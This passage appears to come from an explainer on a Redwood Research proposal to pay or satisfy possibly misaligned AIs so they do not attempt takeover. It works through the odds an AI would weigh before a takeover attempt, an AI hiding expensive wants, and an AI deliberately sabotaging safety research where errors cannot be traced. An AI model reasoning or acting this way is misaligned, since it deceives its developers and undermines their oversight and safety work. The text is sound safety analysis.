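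Redwood Research names three ways this could fail. In one, the AI hides wants that are expensive to satisfy. The procedure would miss them because it covers only cheap outcomes. In the bottom row of the table, a successful takeover is worth ten times as much to the AI as its favourite cheap outcome, so a 10 per cent chance of success is enough to tempt it.

The AI might also be very confident of winning. The threshold applies to the AI's own estimate, so an AI that believed it had a 97 per cent chance of success would still make the attempt, even if its real chance were 50 per cent. The experiments might not reveal this overconfidence, because they give the AI the odds of an artificial lottery, whereas in a real takeover it would have to judge its own abilities.

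The remaining problem is that an AI may not trust its developers to pay it. Developers control much of what an AI sees and can alter what it believes, so it has reason to doubt even its memories of past payments. It might also expect the payments to stop once its developers no longer need its cooperation. Honest experiments help, and so would a system that made it hard for a company to break its promise.

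The calculation is much less favourable for a superintelligence. If it could take over with a probability of 0.999, neither 0.99 satisfaction nor 95 per cent trust would be enough to deter it. Redwood acknowledges this limit, and finds it somewhat implausible that a superintelligence would accept human control unless it was mostly aligned with human aims. The proposal is meant for earlier systems that could help with safety research but couldn't yet defeat their developers.

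### Whether a satisfied AI would still work

People who read drafts of the essay disagreed most about whether satisfying an AI would make it less useful. Some couldn't see why it would, and others were nearly certain that it would. The desire for reward might make an AI try again after its code has failed for the tenth time, so an AI with a guaranteed score might give up sooner.

Redwood Research replies that it would be partly good news if satisfied AIs slacked off, because an AI that cared only about reward would keep working hard for the bonus, however small. AIs that slack off probably aren't pursuing reward ruthlessly enough to take over for it. Developers could also train the AI to work hard despite the payments, but this might make it harder to satisfy. A company that trained away every sign of contentment would then need larger payments to get the same safety, or might find that no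 small payment worked any longer.

Satisfying an AI's wants might even improve its work. If an AI mostly wants to help but cuts corners to get a high score, guaranteeing the score removes its reason for cutting corners. In that case, Redwood would consider dropping the bonus too, so that the AI doesn't have to think about what its graders can check.

### When only ambition is left

Whether satisfying an AI's wants makes it safer depends on what else it wants. A government that feeds its people well may be more stable, but if they fundamentally oppose it, they also have more time and energy to organise a rebellion. Redwood gives the example of an AI for which 90 per cent of its motives take few resources to satisfy and 10 per cent are ambitious. Once the developers have satisfied the first group, ambition may guide almost everything the AI does.

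Suppose an AI can score up to 0.9 points from wants that are easy to satisfy and up to 0.1 from an ambitious one. If the easy wants are half met, the AI can still gain 0.45 points from them and 0.1 from the ambitious want, which is then 18 per cent of the possible gain. If the easy wants are 99 per cent met, they can add only 0.009 points, and the ambitious want makes up 92 per cent of the possible gain. This is a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about oxygen.

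Satisfying the cheap wants still makes the AI less likely to gamble on a takeover, because it gives the AI something to lose. If the AI is 95 per cent sure of payment, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.85, even if cooperating does nothing for its ambition. A successful takeover is worth 1, so the AI would need to think its chance of success was above 0.85. With the cheap wants only half met, 0.43 would be enough.

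The danger is greater where the AI risks little by acting on its ambition. For instance, it could do safety research badly on purpose in a field where nobody can tell deliberate errors from accidental ones. A satisfied AI gets its score anyway, so it gives up less by sabotaging work that it might otherwise have done properly to earn that score.

Developers would therefore want evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to get than a list of the ones that are. If an AI misbehaved to get reward and stopped once developers gave it the reward, they might wrongly conclude that it had never wanted anything else. Redwood suggests that developers who are unsure could satisfy only some of the copies working on safety research, so that they don't depend entirely on either satisfied or unsatisfied copies.
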